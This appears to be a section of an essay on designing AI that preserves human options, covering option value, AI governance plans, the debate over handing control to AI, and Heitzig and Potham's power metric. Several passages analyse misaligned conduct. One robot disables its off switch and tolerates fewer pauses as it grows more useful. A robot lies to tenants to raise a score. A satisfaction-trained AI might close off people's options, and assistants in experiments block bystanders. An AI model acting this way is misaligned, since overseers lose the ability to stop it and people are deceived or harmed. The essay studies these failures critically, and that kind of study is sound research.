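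Treating adaptation as a justification would also excuse far too much. An AI could move an elderly man into a care home against his will, wait two years, and defend the move by pointing out that he rates his life as highly as before. The same defence would cover almost any settled outcome that people survive. If Laurin and colleagues are right that people accept outcomes more readily when they can't avoid them, the AI would do even better by telling him from the start that the move was final. A system trained to raise satisfaction ratings would therefore have some incentive to close off alternatives, or to make people believe it had. A measure of options doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on how he feels about the move. He has fewer options once he can no longer choose to live at home, even if he grows fond of the care home.

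## When is keeping an option open worth its cost?

An AI that protects people's options often has to give something up. The city in the first section left land unbuilt so that later residents could decide its use, which left fewer flats for people looking for homes now. Economists worked out in the 1970s when such a sacrifice is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the problem for natural environments. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

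### Waiting for news

Suppose the city's empty land is an old wood, and a developer wants to build flats there. A flood survey will come out in a few years. Building now is worth 10 (in millions, say) before the survey appears. There is then an even chance that the wood turns out to do nothing against floods, in which case the flats are worth another 20, and an even chance that the city needed the wood, in which case they cost it 30. Nobody can put an old wood back. Building now is therefore worth

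10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 = 5

Since 5 is more than the zero the city gets by never building, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the flats. According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, most such studies compare averages in this way, as if the council had to decide today. But the council can also wait for the survey. It then gives up the first 10 and builds only if the news is good, which is worth

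½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10

Waiting is worth twice as much as building now. For building now to win, the immediate gain would have to be more than 15.

The council doesn't need to be cautious to reach this answer, because the sums give no extra weight to losses. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Waiting helps because it lets the council take the 20 and refuse the −30. Kreps's diner gained from a longer menu in the same way, but she gave up nothing to get it.

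Arrow and Fisher called this gain *quasi-option value*, and economists have since measured it in two ways. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, treats it as the value of the news to a council that has already decided not to build yet. Without the news, that council would later decline to build because the average is −5, and would get nothing, so the news is worth 10. The OECD instead compares waiting with the better of the council's two possible commitments today, building (5) or protecting the wood for ever (0), which gives 10 − 5 = 5. The OECD's figure is easier to use because waiting is better whenever it is above zero. Fisher's figure is never negative, so the council would still have to check that it exceeds the 5 given up by not building today.

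### What the answer depends on

Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Version of the example | Building now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 5 | 10 |
| The city can undo the building for free | 20 | 10 |
| No survey is coming | 5 | 0 |
| The survey is right only 80% of the time | 5 | 5 |
| The wood is 80% likely to be useless against floods | 20 | 16 |

If the city could remove the flats and restore the wood at no cost, it should build at once and reverse the decision if the news is bad. Building now is still better if restoration costs less than 20. The OECD notes that irreversibility is a matter of degree. A replanted forest may look just like the lost one but have a different ecology.

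Waiting is also pointless unless it will bring fairly reliable information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone builds. A flood survey fits that assumption. But the council may be able to find out whether people would enjoy living beside the wood only by building there. In that case, it would learn more by building a few flats at the edge than by waiting, and most of the wood would survive.

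Someone also has to act on what the survey finds. Suppose the next council does so with probability *q*, and otherwise relies on the old averages and doesn't build. Waiting is then worth 10*q*, which is better than building now only if *q* is more than one half. If a council that ignores the survey would build anyway, waiting is worth 15*q* − 5, and *q* has to be more than two-thirds.

Finally, people must not lose too much by waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail for people unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later. A family living in a hostel while the council waits for its survey may well be among them.

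Postponing action can keep one option open while closing another, so it isn't always obvious which course counts as waiting. The OECD gives the example of climate change. Money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, which seems to favour delay, but the warming that happens in the meantime is also hard to reverse.

Few studies have measured how large quasi-option value is. The OECD describes a 2002 study by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified keeping more of Costa Rica's tropical forest. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest benefits the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, people valued the chance to learn more for a year before committing at over 75% of what they would pay on average. Because these results differ so much, a planner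 can't assume that the value of waiting is either negligible or decisive.

### Options that work without being used

The council gains from waiting because it might later use the option it kept. People can also gain from an option they never use. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to a firm, party or state that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain, which he called *voice*. When people can leave, a provider or ruler has a reason to treat those who stay well.

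Suppose the flat-hunter has moved in and her boiler breaks. A repair would cost her landlord £500, and an empty flat would cost him £2,000 in lost rent. If she has a break clause, the repair is cheaper for him as long as he thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that a cold flat would make her use it. She gets her heating and stays. Under the binding lease, he would lose nothing by ignoring her unless the law forced him to act.

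The experiments on reversible choices couldn't have detected this benefit, because a poster doesn't improve when its owner is free to exchange it. In the earlier comparison of the two leases, being bound made the woman like her flat half a point more. If the landlord kept the flat half a point better for fear of losing her, a contented tenant would do as well with the break clause as without it. Effective empowerment wouldn't capture the benefit either, because it counts only the influence people actually use.

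Hirschman didn't think that making it easier to leave was always better. He noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about service left, so the railways no longer heard the loudest complaints, and public money covered the losses. Leaving puts pressure on a provider only if the provider suffers when people go, and a ruler may be glad to see his critics emigrate.

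Keeping an option open also requires maintaining a usable alternative. If the city from the first section hands its lettings to an automated system but keeps a small office of human agents, it pays their wages every year and may never need them, but it can credibly threaten to switch back. Once the agents have gone and the records are out of date, the city is locked in, and the operator can raise its fees or neglect the tenants.

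But lock-in can sometimes be the better outcome. Suppose that building in the wood brings only 2 at first and that the next council will certainly build, whatever the survey finds. Building now is worth −3, waiting is worth −5, and protecting the wood for ever is worth 0, so the present council should protect it and take the option away from its successor. People who write constitutions reason this way when they prevent an ordinary majority from removing some rights. However, the present council has to be right about its successor, which will know more about floods.

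### Humanity's options

The philosopher William MacAskill applies similar reasoning to the whole future. He uses the word *viatopia* for a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to get close to the best possible future, even if nobody can yet say what that future looks like. A teenager with no idea what career she wants can still see that a good education will help. MacAskill thinks people about to develop superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans in every field) are in a similar position. Past attempts to design a perfect society look terrible to later generations, but dealing with urgent problems one at a time gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

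His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes preserving optionality, so that a wide variety of futures remains possible, along with wealth, knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, people able and motivated to reflect on their values, debates that better arguments tend to win, and ways of making decisions that reflect what people care about. These other items supply much of what the council needed, and optionality could be worth very little without them. Reflection and debate produce new information, good decision-making makes it more likely that someone will use it, and a low risk of catastrophe makes waiting safer.

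But MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which is itself a mild form of lock-in. This resembles the constitutional case, except that what becomes permanent is mostly a way of making decisions.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier promoted the *long reflection*, a period in which humanity is safe from calamity and works out what the best kind of society would be before committing to one. MacAskill now treats it as one possible viatopia among others. It fits the model's condition of irreversibility well, since some decisions about settling space or handing power to AI might last indefinitely. It is more doubtful that we would learn enough by waiting. A flood survey has a method and a publication date, whereas people have debated ethics for thousands of years without settling it. Debate does sometimes change minds, as it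 did about slavery, but in the wood example, news that was right less than 80% of the time wasn't worth waiting for. And if powerful AI could cure diseases, people it might have saved would die during the delay.

### Will later generations use the option well?

People who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good on balance can still argue for preventing extinction, because extinction is permanent, while people who survive can learn more and change course. Winston Oswald-Drummond objects in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* that if the future goes very badly, the people or machines in charge probably lack the power or the will to put it right, since otherwise it would not have gone so badly.

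In the example of the wood, the value of waiting depends on which councils hold office where the city needs the wood. Suppose half of all possible future councils would follow the survey and half would build regardless. If both kinds are equally likely whether or not the city needs the wood, waiting is worth 2.5. But if the councils that would follow the survey hold office only where the wood is useless, and the others only where it is essential, waiting is worth −5, because none of the councils that would follow the survey are in a position to prevent a flood, even though they still make up half the total.

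Oswald-Drummond quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who apply the point to space. Future people would have to be fairly unselfish to decide against settling space for moral reasons, and people like that would probably have settled it fairly well anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, including AI with the wrong goals. Oswald-Drummond also quotes Lukas Gloor, who remarks that nobody's main worry is a future run by careful thinkers with good intentions. Even good intentions might not be enough if people spread across space before agreeing on anything, since the distances between settlements would make later coordination hard.

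These arguments don't support letting humanity die out, as Oswald-Drummond says explicitly while recommending some effort to make the future better if humanity survives. Gloor also gives option value some weight. Later generations will know more about the world, and there will still be some risks to reduce even after long reflection. One commenter adds that keeping options open includes preserving the option of losing control.

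The objection defeats the claim that we can safely leave everything to our successors. How much it reduces the value of keeping options open depends on how often good and bad agents share power. Oswald-Drummond considers mainly the worst futures, where decent people control nothing. In a future where they control some institutions but not others, a court that can still strike down a law or an engineer who can still switch off a system may keep things from getting worse. So the objection gives us a reason to care about who holds an option as well as whether it exists. Spreading options among many people gives some protection against any one of them being a bad successor, but makes it harder to agree on using them.

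### Preparing governments to choose

*Radical optionality* is a plan for putting governments in a position to make good decisions about AI later. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build up their ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within ten years.
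2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should respond.
3. A technology with such large military as well as civilian uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption sets Winter and Bullock's plan apart from waiting. The council in the wood example could do nothing for years and still be able to choose. In their account, though, a government that does nothing will have no staff who understand the news when it arrives and no legal power to respond.

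Many of their policies are therefore ways to gather information. They want AI companies to publish their safety plans, as laws in California and New York already require, and to report more sensitive details privately to a federal agency. They also want outside audits, tests of new models, and protection for employees who report serious dangers even when no one has broken a law. The burden can be light. They say a reporting rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

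Other policies concern governments' ability to act. Governments should pay enough to hire experts, share information securely with one another, and help companies protect their models from theft. They should also avoid writing into law details that will soon be out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

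Winter and Bullock also oppose a form of lock-in. In 2025 a bill before Congress would have stopped American states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have been unlikely either to repeal the ban or to pass federal rules. Winter and Bullock think Congress should override state laws only once it has decided what should replace them.

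The essay answers four objections. One is that a government with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that information gathering is less open to abuse than stronger powers would be. Another is that flexible rules give officials power at the expense of voters. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this conflict, but think an unprepared government is more likely to take over AI development in a panic, which would be even less democratic.

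The worry Winter and Bullock take most seriously is that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself. They therefore leave out wider emergency powers and suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. The fourth objection is that private bodies could do the regulating. Winter and Bullock think such bodies would help, but they argue that someone has to license them and that a group of companies can't force a reckless competitor to obey its standards.

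The plan is "radical" in how much it would have governments spend. Winter and Bullock call for "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", since even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify this. The argument is convincing for a policy that at worst has no effect. But if a policy also has a small chance of helping a government entrench itself, the size of the transition makes that harm larger too. The argument for almost unlimited spending therefore applies best to measures that are hard to misuse, such as safety testing.

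Delaying strict rules keeps open the option of writing better ones, but AI companies keep building in the meantime, and some of what they build may be impossible to undo. Winter and Bullock reply that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, and that authoritarian states would continue their research anyway. But the historical record is a weak guide to a technology they expect to be nearly unprecedented. Gathering information and hiring experts make sense whether or not strict rules are needed now, so their argument supports those measures better than it supports delaying the rules.

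One reader of a shorter version by Bullock (2026) pointed out that the US Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, a main regulator of technology, which would make it harder to build an expert staff. Another noted that governments still have to decide when to use the option. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, which would settle part of that question in advance.

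### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

All these plans assume that people will make the later choices. In November 2026, leading figures in the AI industry argued publicly about whether people always should. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believed humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, refusing to do so becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use more once the cars have a better safety record.

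Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions.

Others in the industry had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta: "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch". His colleague Dean Ball complained of a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the force driving society. He says in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI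 Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that people hold this view because they think the outcome is "inevitable", not because they think it is good.

Amodei responded the day the Axios report came out. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without "actually doing anything different in their products". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) notes that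 Axios stood by its report. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the two men's stated positions are closer than the argument suggests.

The comparison with self-driving cars is sound up to a point. Each journey is a small trial, the accident figures build up, and people can take the wheel again if the figures get worse. More people die on the roads while they insist on driving themselves, so keeping control does harm that appeals to agency don't remove. Letting an AI govern a society is different because, as with the wood, there is no series of small trials and the decision may be impossible to reverse. An AI's record while people can still replace it is also limited evidence of how it would treat them once they can't, because its conduct may change, as a landlord's may when a tenant loses her break clause.

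Amodei's line between tasks and governance is therefore sensible, but it may be hard to maintain. Each task might be easy to take back on its own, but once people have handed over enough of them, nobody remembers how to do the whole job. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that in five to 20 years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore". They would still have the legal right to overrule the machines but couldn't tell when they should. Amodei accepts that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors, though the Straits Times notes that he didn't say where to set them. Anthropic has said that its Claude models wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026.

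### How much do satisfaction studies tell us here?

The experiments on posters and prints are mainly evidence about what people lose by waiting. If Gilbert and Ebert are right, people who live through a long reflection, with every large question still open, may be less content with their society than people who think its form is settled. That loss would need to be counted along with the 10 that the council gives up by waiting. But the students in those experiments had little to gain by changing their minds, so we can learn almost nothing from their ratings about the value of avoiding a disaster.

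Levitt's coin-toss study suggests that people facing big decisions are too slow to make a change, and players in Shin and Ariely's laboratory game paid to keep doors open that they didn't need. If governments behave the same way, they will spend too much on keeping options and then fail to use them. The record of laws that Congress repealed or left alone would be better evidence about governments than a laboratory game is.

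Because people adapt, their ratings are even less useful for judging a permanent choice afterwards. People might report that they were happy under a government run by AI because it was good, because they had got used to it, or because they had accepted that they couldn't go back. It is also impossible to survey the later residents for whom the council kept the wood. If it had built the flats instead, those residents might have grown up without the wood, never missed it, and, until the river rose, rated their lives as highly as anyone else.

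## Can an option-preserving AI be designed around human limits?

Empowerment counts everything a person could do if she never made a mistake. A list of 200 flats therefore scores 7.6 bits even if she stops reading after the first twenty. An AI designed around human limits needs a measure that reflects *bounded rationality*, the limits on attention, knowledge and reasoning that make people choose imperfectly. Heitzig and Potham designed their power metric to account for these limits.

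### Counting the goals a person would really reach

The metric starts from a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states of the world that would satisfy it, such as all the states in which she lives somewhere quiet. The robot, which can be any AI system, forms no belief about which goal is hers. It has a model of how she would behave if she had each one, including her habits, her mistakes and what she expects other people to do. From this it works out *C*(*g*), the chance that she attains goal *g*, discounted a little for every step it takes. Her power in bits is then

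power = log₂ [ sum over goals *g* of *C*(*g*)ᶻ ]

Because the exponent *z* is greater than 1, goals a person can reliably reach count for more. Suppose *z* is 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes gets 1² + 1² = 2, or one bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results, gets 4 × (½)² = 1, or zero bits. In the hallway where every door leads to a random room, the woman gets 4 × (¼)² = ¼, or −2 bits. If all four doors worked, she would get +2 bits. Heitzig and Potham prefer *z* = 2 partly for this symmetry between full control and none.

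The formula comes from conditions that a measure of power should meet. One is that adding an unattainable goal doesn't change a person's power. Another is that delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations gives the person more power.

The metric then combines people into one total, which the robot tries to keep low. With the inequality setting at 1, each person adds 1/*N* to the total, where *N* is the effective number of goals she can attain. If the flat-hunter has 200 flats and a stranger has two, finding the flat-hunter another 200 lowers the total by 0.0025, while finding the stranger one more lowers it by 0.167. If the robot takes someone from two goals to one, the total rises by ½, and no gain for another person who also started with two can make up for that.

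Finally, the robot adds up the results over time, giving extra weight to periods when people have little power and to uncertainty about the future. It picks high-scoring actions more often than low-scoring ones, but it doesn't always pick the top one. Heitzig and Potham expect their metric to miss some important aspects of power, and a robot that maximised it might sacrifice those aspects completely.

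### Why six flats can beat 200

In their simplest example, the robot decides how many options to offer, and each option achieves a different goal. The person is more likely to pick the right option than any other, but she sometimes errs. With *k* options, she picks the right one with probability

*p* = *e*ᵇ / (*e*ᵇ + *k* − 1)

Here *b* measures her rationality. At *b* = 0 she picks at random, and at very high values she almost never errs. Her power is log₂(*k* · *p*ᶻ), so another option helps by raising *k* and hurts by lowering *p*. To find the best *k*, we take the logarithm of *k* · *p*ᶻ and set its slope to zero:

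1/*k* = *z* / (*e*ᵇ + *k* − 1), which gives *k* = (*e*ᵇ − 1) / (*z* − 1)

With *z* = 2, the robot offers about 6 options to someone with *b* = 2 and about 19 to someone with *b* = 3. The table shows how power changes with menu length when *b* = 2.

| Options offered | Chance she picks the right one | Power if *z* = 2 | Power if *z* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 0.82 |
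| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 1.84 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 2.49 |
| 200 | 4% | −1.96 | 2.84 |

With *z* = 2, any menu of more than 40 options is worse than no choice. With *z* = 1, longer menus always score higher, although the gains become tiny. With *z* = 1.1, the best menu has 64 options. So the number six depends as much on how much the designer values reliability as on human limits, and *z* = 2 is justified by mathematical neatness rather than by any study of how people choose.

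Even with the best menu, she ends up with the wrong option 40% of the time. A designer who finds that error rate too high can raise *z*. With *z* = 10 and *b* = 3, the robot offers two options and she picks the right one 95% of the time.

The example also treats choosing the second-best flat as a complete failure. Most people who miss the ideal flat on a long list still find a decent one, so the formula probably overstates how much a long list harms them.

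The formula does fit one pattern in the evidence on choice overload, that the best menu size varies with the situation. Heitzig and Potham let *b* vary too, and suggest estimating it from observation. Time pressure, complicated options and unclear preferences would plausibly lower it. A robot that accounted for this would have a reason to give people more time or a clearer layout, since raising *b* from 2 to 3 triples the number of options they can handle.

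### Orders, pauses and the off switch

A second example concerns when to obey. A person wants the robot to do either A or B, but each time she gives or confirms an order, there is a 10% chance that she says the wrong thing. If her orders conflict, they start again. Each step of delay reduces the value of success by about 1% (a discount factor of 0.99). Her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 if the robot acts on her first order, 0.964 if it waits for two matching orders, and 0.958 if it waits for three. The robot therefore asks her to confirm once, which reduces the chance that it does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%.

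If the human erred only 1% of the time, the robot would act on her first order. It never asks indefinitely, because then she could achieve neither goal. This improves on the copilot that kept a lander hovering to preserve its options. The robot also makes binding promises about how it will respond to her orders, because she can plan better when she knows what each order will do.

So far there is little experimental evidence for any of this. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a simulated robot in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without being told where the person wanted to go. They say tests with real people are crucially needed.

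Some of their results are unwelcome. In one example, the robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. A working pause button gives the person one more bit of power, because she can press it or not, but she loses the robot's help while it is paused. In one simulation she had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, so the robot left the pause button working only if it expected her to press it less than about one time in 11. Destroying the robot would end its help permanently, so it left the destroy button working only if she was very unlikely to press it.

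The more useful such a robot becomes, the fewer pauses it will accept. It also relies on its own estimate of how useful it is, so if it wrongly believed it was helping, it would disable the off switch just when people needed it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will one day start acting at random or even against human power. They propose this mainly to stop people from depending on the robot too much, but it might also lead the robot to value the off switch more.

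The robot might also manipulate what people expect of each other, although Heitzig and Potham don't analyse this formally. Suppose the tenants in a block of flats would each pay towards a new boiler if they thought their neighbours would, but none of them thinks so. The robot could tell each tenant that the others had already agreed. If they all believed it, they would all pay, and everyone's power would rise. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot predicts. That probably wouldn't prevent this deception, because the tenants would expect everyone to pay and the robot would correctly predict the same.

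### Overload counts, contentment doesn't

The metric captures choice overload only when it stops people from attaining their goals. If a long list makes the flat-hunter choose badly or give up, she attains fewer of her possible goals and her power falls. Similarly, a large jam display would reduce shoppers' power if it made those who wanted jam leave without any. People who chose from 30 chocolates gave lower ratings, but the metric would not reflect this unless they had picked the wrong one.

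Because the robot also models what other people do, the metric can in principle cover the night cashier, who is more likely to be robbed if he can open the safe. But it handles temptation badly. Suppose a diner plans in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but can't resist a burger when it is on the menu. She then always attains the goal of eating a burger and never the goal of eating a vegetarian lunch, which gives her 0 bits. If the robot removes the burger, the reverse is true and she still has 0 bits. The metric can't rank her morning plan above her lunchtime craving, because it counts both as goals she might have. Removing the burger would raise her score only if eating it made her less able to attain goals later, as an addiction would.

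The findings on reversible decisions and adaptation do not change the metric. A tenant with a break clause can attain more goals than one without, even if she likes her flat less. If high rents trap a tenant, she has lost power even if she is now as happy as before. A designer could add "being content with her home" to the list of goals and model how a break clause affects it, but it would still be one goal among hundreds.

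Measuring capability rather than contentment keeps an AI from getting credit when people adapt to losing options. The score of Heitzig and Potham's robot would not rise if the elderly man forced into a care home came to like it there. Leaving out contentment is a defect if people really are more content once a choice is final, but an assistant can address this by letting people ask to be bound to their decisions.

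Because the metric ignores satisfaction, a high score also doesn't prove benefit, since a person could have many bits of power and be miserable. The metric strengthens the step of the proxy argument that assumed people choose well, because it counts only the goals they would really attain. But the argument still depends on the assumption that being able to attain more goals is good for them.

### Helping one person at another's expense

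An assistant can allow for its user's limits and still harm someone else. Yang and colleagues studied this in their box-moving grid worlds, where the user and a bystander each walk to a goal that reappears elsewhere once they reach it. They trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to infer and serve the user's goal. They checked whether the bystander's actions made less difference to its own future than they would have if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened at each level of ability.

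| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant did similar harm when they could move only nearby boxes, but differed greatly when they could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant serving one inferred goal froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to do so. Empowerment assistants that could move any box did less harm than those that had to stand next to a box to move it, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

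Some of the harm came from physical obstruction. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the trial. Another built a narrow passage and stood in it.

In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never let it out because doing so wouldn't help the user. That counts as disempowerment only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. With no assistant, the bystander would also have stayed in the corner. The percentages may therefore overstate how often the assistant leaves people worse off than they would be without it.

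An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts. The ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached her own goals less often with the joint version. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each one could do.

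Another drawback of adding up bits is that going from 200 flats to 400 is worth one bit, the same as going from one flat to two. Doubling the flat-hunter's list by taking away a stranger's only alternative would therefore leave the sum unchanged, and an assistant that maximised the sum would have no reason to avoid it. Heitzig and Potham's way of combining people's scores rules this trade out. But their grid world had only one person, so it provides no evidence about how a robot using their metric would treat bystanders.

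### Other ways to allow for human limits

A less ambitious design only sets a minimum for human power. In one version that Heitzig and Potham describe, the robot may take an action only if it expects people's combined long-term power to be at least as great as if power stayed at today's level. Within that limit, it helps its user by estimating what she wants, so it has no reason to add a 201st listing.

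However, power can fall for reasons unrelated to the robot. If rents are rising across the city, every available action, including doing nothing, may leave people below the floor. Comparing each action with doing nothing, as the penalty for lost reachability does, would solve this, but would also let the robot stand by during a decline it could have prevented. A combined floor also allows one person to lose if others gain enough. Giving everyone a separate floor would prevent that, but would forbid ordinary acts such as renting the last flat in a building to one of two applicants.

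Another design shows a short list and keeps every other option available behind a button. Heitzig and Potham's metric suits this design because it counts a flat behind the button only to the extent that the woman would find it. The metric also suggests that sorting options can be better than cutting them. If a person with *b* = 2 searches a single list of 36 flats, she finds the right one 17% of the time and has 0.1 bits of power. If the assistant sorts the flats into six groups of six, and she is as good at picking the right group as the right flat, she succeeds 36% of the time and has 2.2 bits. That is twice the power she would have if the assistant showed her six flats and dropped the rest. The gain shrinks if the groups are confusing.

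Neither design helps someone who wants fewer options. In a forum comment, Stephen Zhao gives the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Both groups want to commit to something and accept the consequences, even though it limits what they can do next. Changing how far ahead the AI looks doesn't solve the problem. With a short horizon it neglects the future, and with a long one it may never let people spend their money, because money keeps options open. Zhao considers an AI that switches from protecting options to serving a goal when it detects that a person means to commit, but he expects this to cause new problems.

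Detection is easier if the person asks for a limit herself. An assistant could lock her savings for a year on request, after asking her to confirm, perhaps the next day in case she acted on impulse. This would suit both people who like having a way out and people who don't. The assistant would still have to refuse some requests, or at least limit how long the locks last, because someone may be pressuring her and because she couldn't undo a mistake if nobody could open the lock.

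For the last design, Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over possible goals with one that gives more weight to goals the assistant has learned are likely. An assistant that learns quickly would behave much like one that infers goals, while one that learns nothing would protect all goals equally. The weighting would fix the problem of the padded list of studios, since flats that serve no likely goal would add almost nothing to the assistant's score. It would also bring back the problems of guessing what people want, including reliance on preferences they have outgrown, though Heitzig and Potham's model would reduce that reliance because it can unlearn as well as learn. The assistant could also raise its score by steering the woman towards goals that are easy to attain.

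These designs can work together. If the assistant uses the goals it has learned only to choose which six flats appear first, a wrong guess means the woman has to click a few more times, but if it uses them to decide which offers to let lapse, she could lose the flat she wanted. It therefore makes sense for the assistant to use its guesses about her goals to decide what to show her and, regardless of those guesses, to protect options that would be hard to recover.

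### Does a fence on the stairs empower anyone?

The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* started a long argument on AI forums, where one reader pointed out that people often restrict their own options for safety. A fence at the top of the stairs stops a child from jumping down them. The law limits the sale of dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets keep live wires out of reach. An AI that removed such restrictions to give people more options would make the world much worse.

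A defender of empowerment replied, much as Schmidt argues about smoking, that these restrictions leave people with more options in the long run, because death, disability and addiction remove so many. The critic answered that this works only if the AI expects people to make mistakes. A perfectly rational person never falls down the stairs by accident, so for her the fence is only an obstacle. The AI needs a model of human irrationality to recognize the fence's value. The critic thought building such a model was an ill-defined problem that contained most of the difficulty of alignment, which empowerment was supposed to avoid.

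The defender denied that the AI needs such a model, arguing that it should judge the child's options by its own better understanding of the world, not the child's, and would then put up the fence. But that understanding includes predicting that the child will fall, which is a prediction about human error, so the defender implicitly concedes some of the point.

Predicting what people do is still easier than deciding which of their actions are mistakes. Accident statistics are enough to classify falls on the stairs as mistakes, because almost nobody wants to fall. Drug use is harder to classify. Two people may take the same drug equally often, one because she enjoys it and the other because she can't stop. To tell them apart, the AI has to know something about what each wants.

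Heitzig and Potham's metric has the same difficulty. It requires a model of how people behave given each goal, but an observer sees only the behaviour. If the flat-hunter takes a noisy flat, she may have wanted a quiet one and chosen badly, or she may like living above a bar. The first explanation implies a low *b* and a short menu, while the second implies a high *b* and a longer menu. Heitzig and Potham hope to learn the model mostly from statistics about people in general, which is easier than working out what one particular person wants. They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which flaws in training produce a convenient but inaccurate model of people. A robot that overestimated people's rationality would also overestimate their power.

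So the objection is right that an option-preserving AI needs a model of human error. Whether this defeats the approach depends on how good the model has to be. A rough model is enough for fences and sockets. It may also be enough for shortlisting flats if the tenant can still see the others, because she can then overrule the assistant when it underestimates her. Reversible choices would help the assistant improve its model, since a tenant who uses her break clause after a month gives it some evidence that the flat was a mistake. The model has to be much better if the AI removes an option for someone's own good and she cannot get it back.
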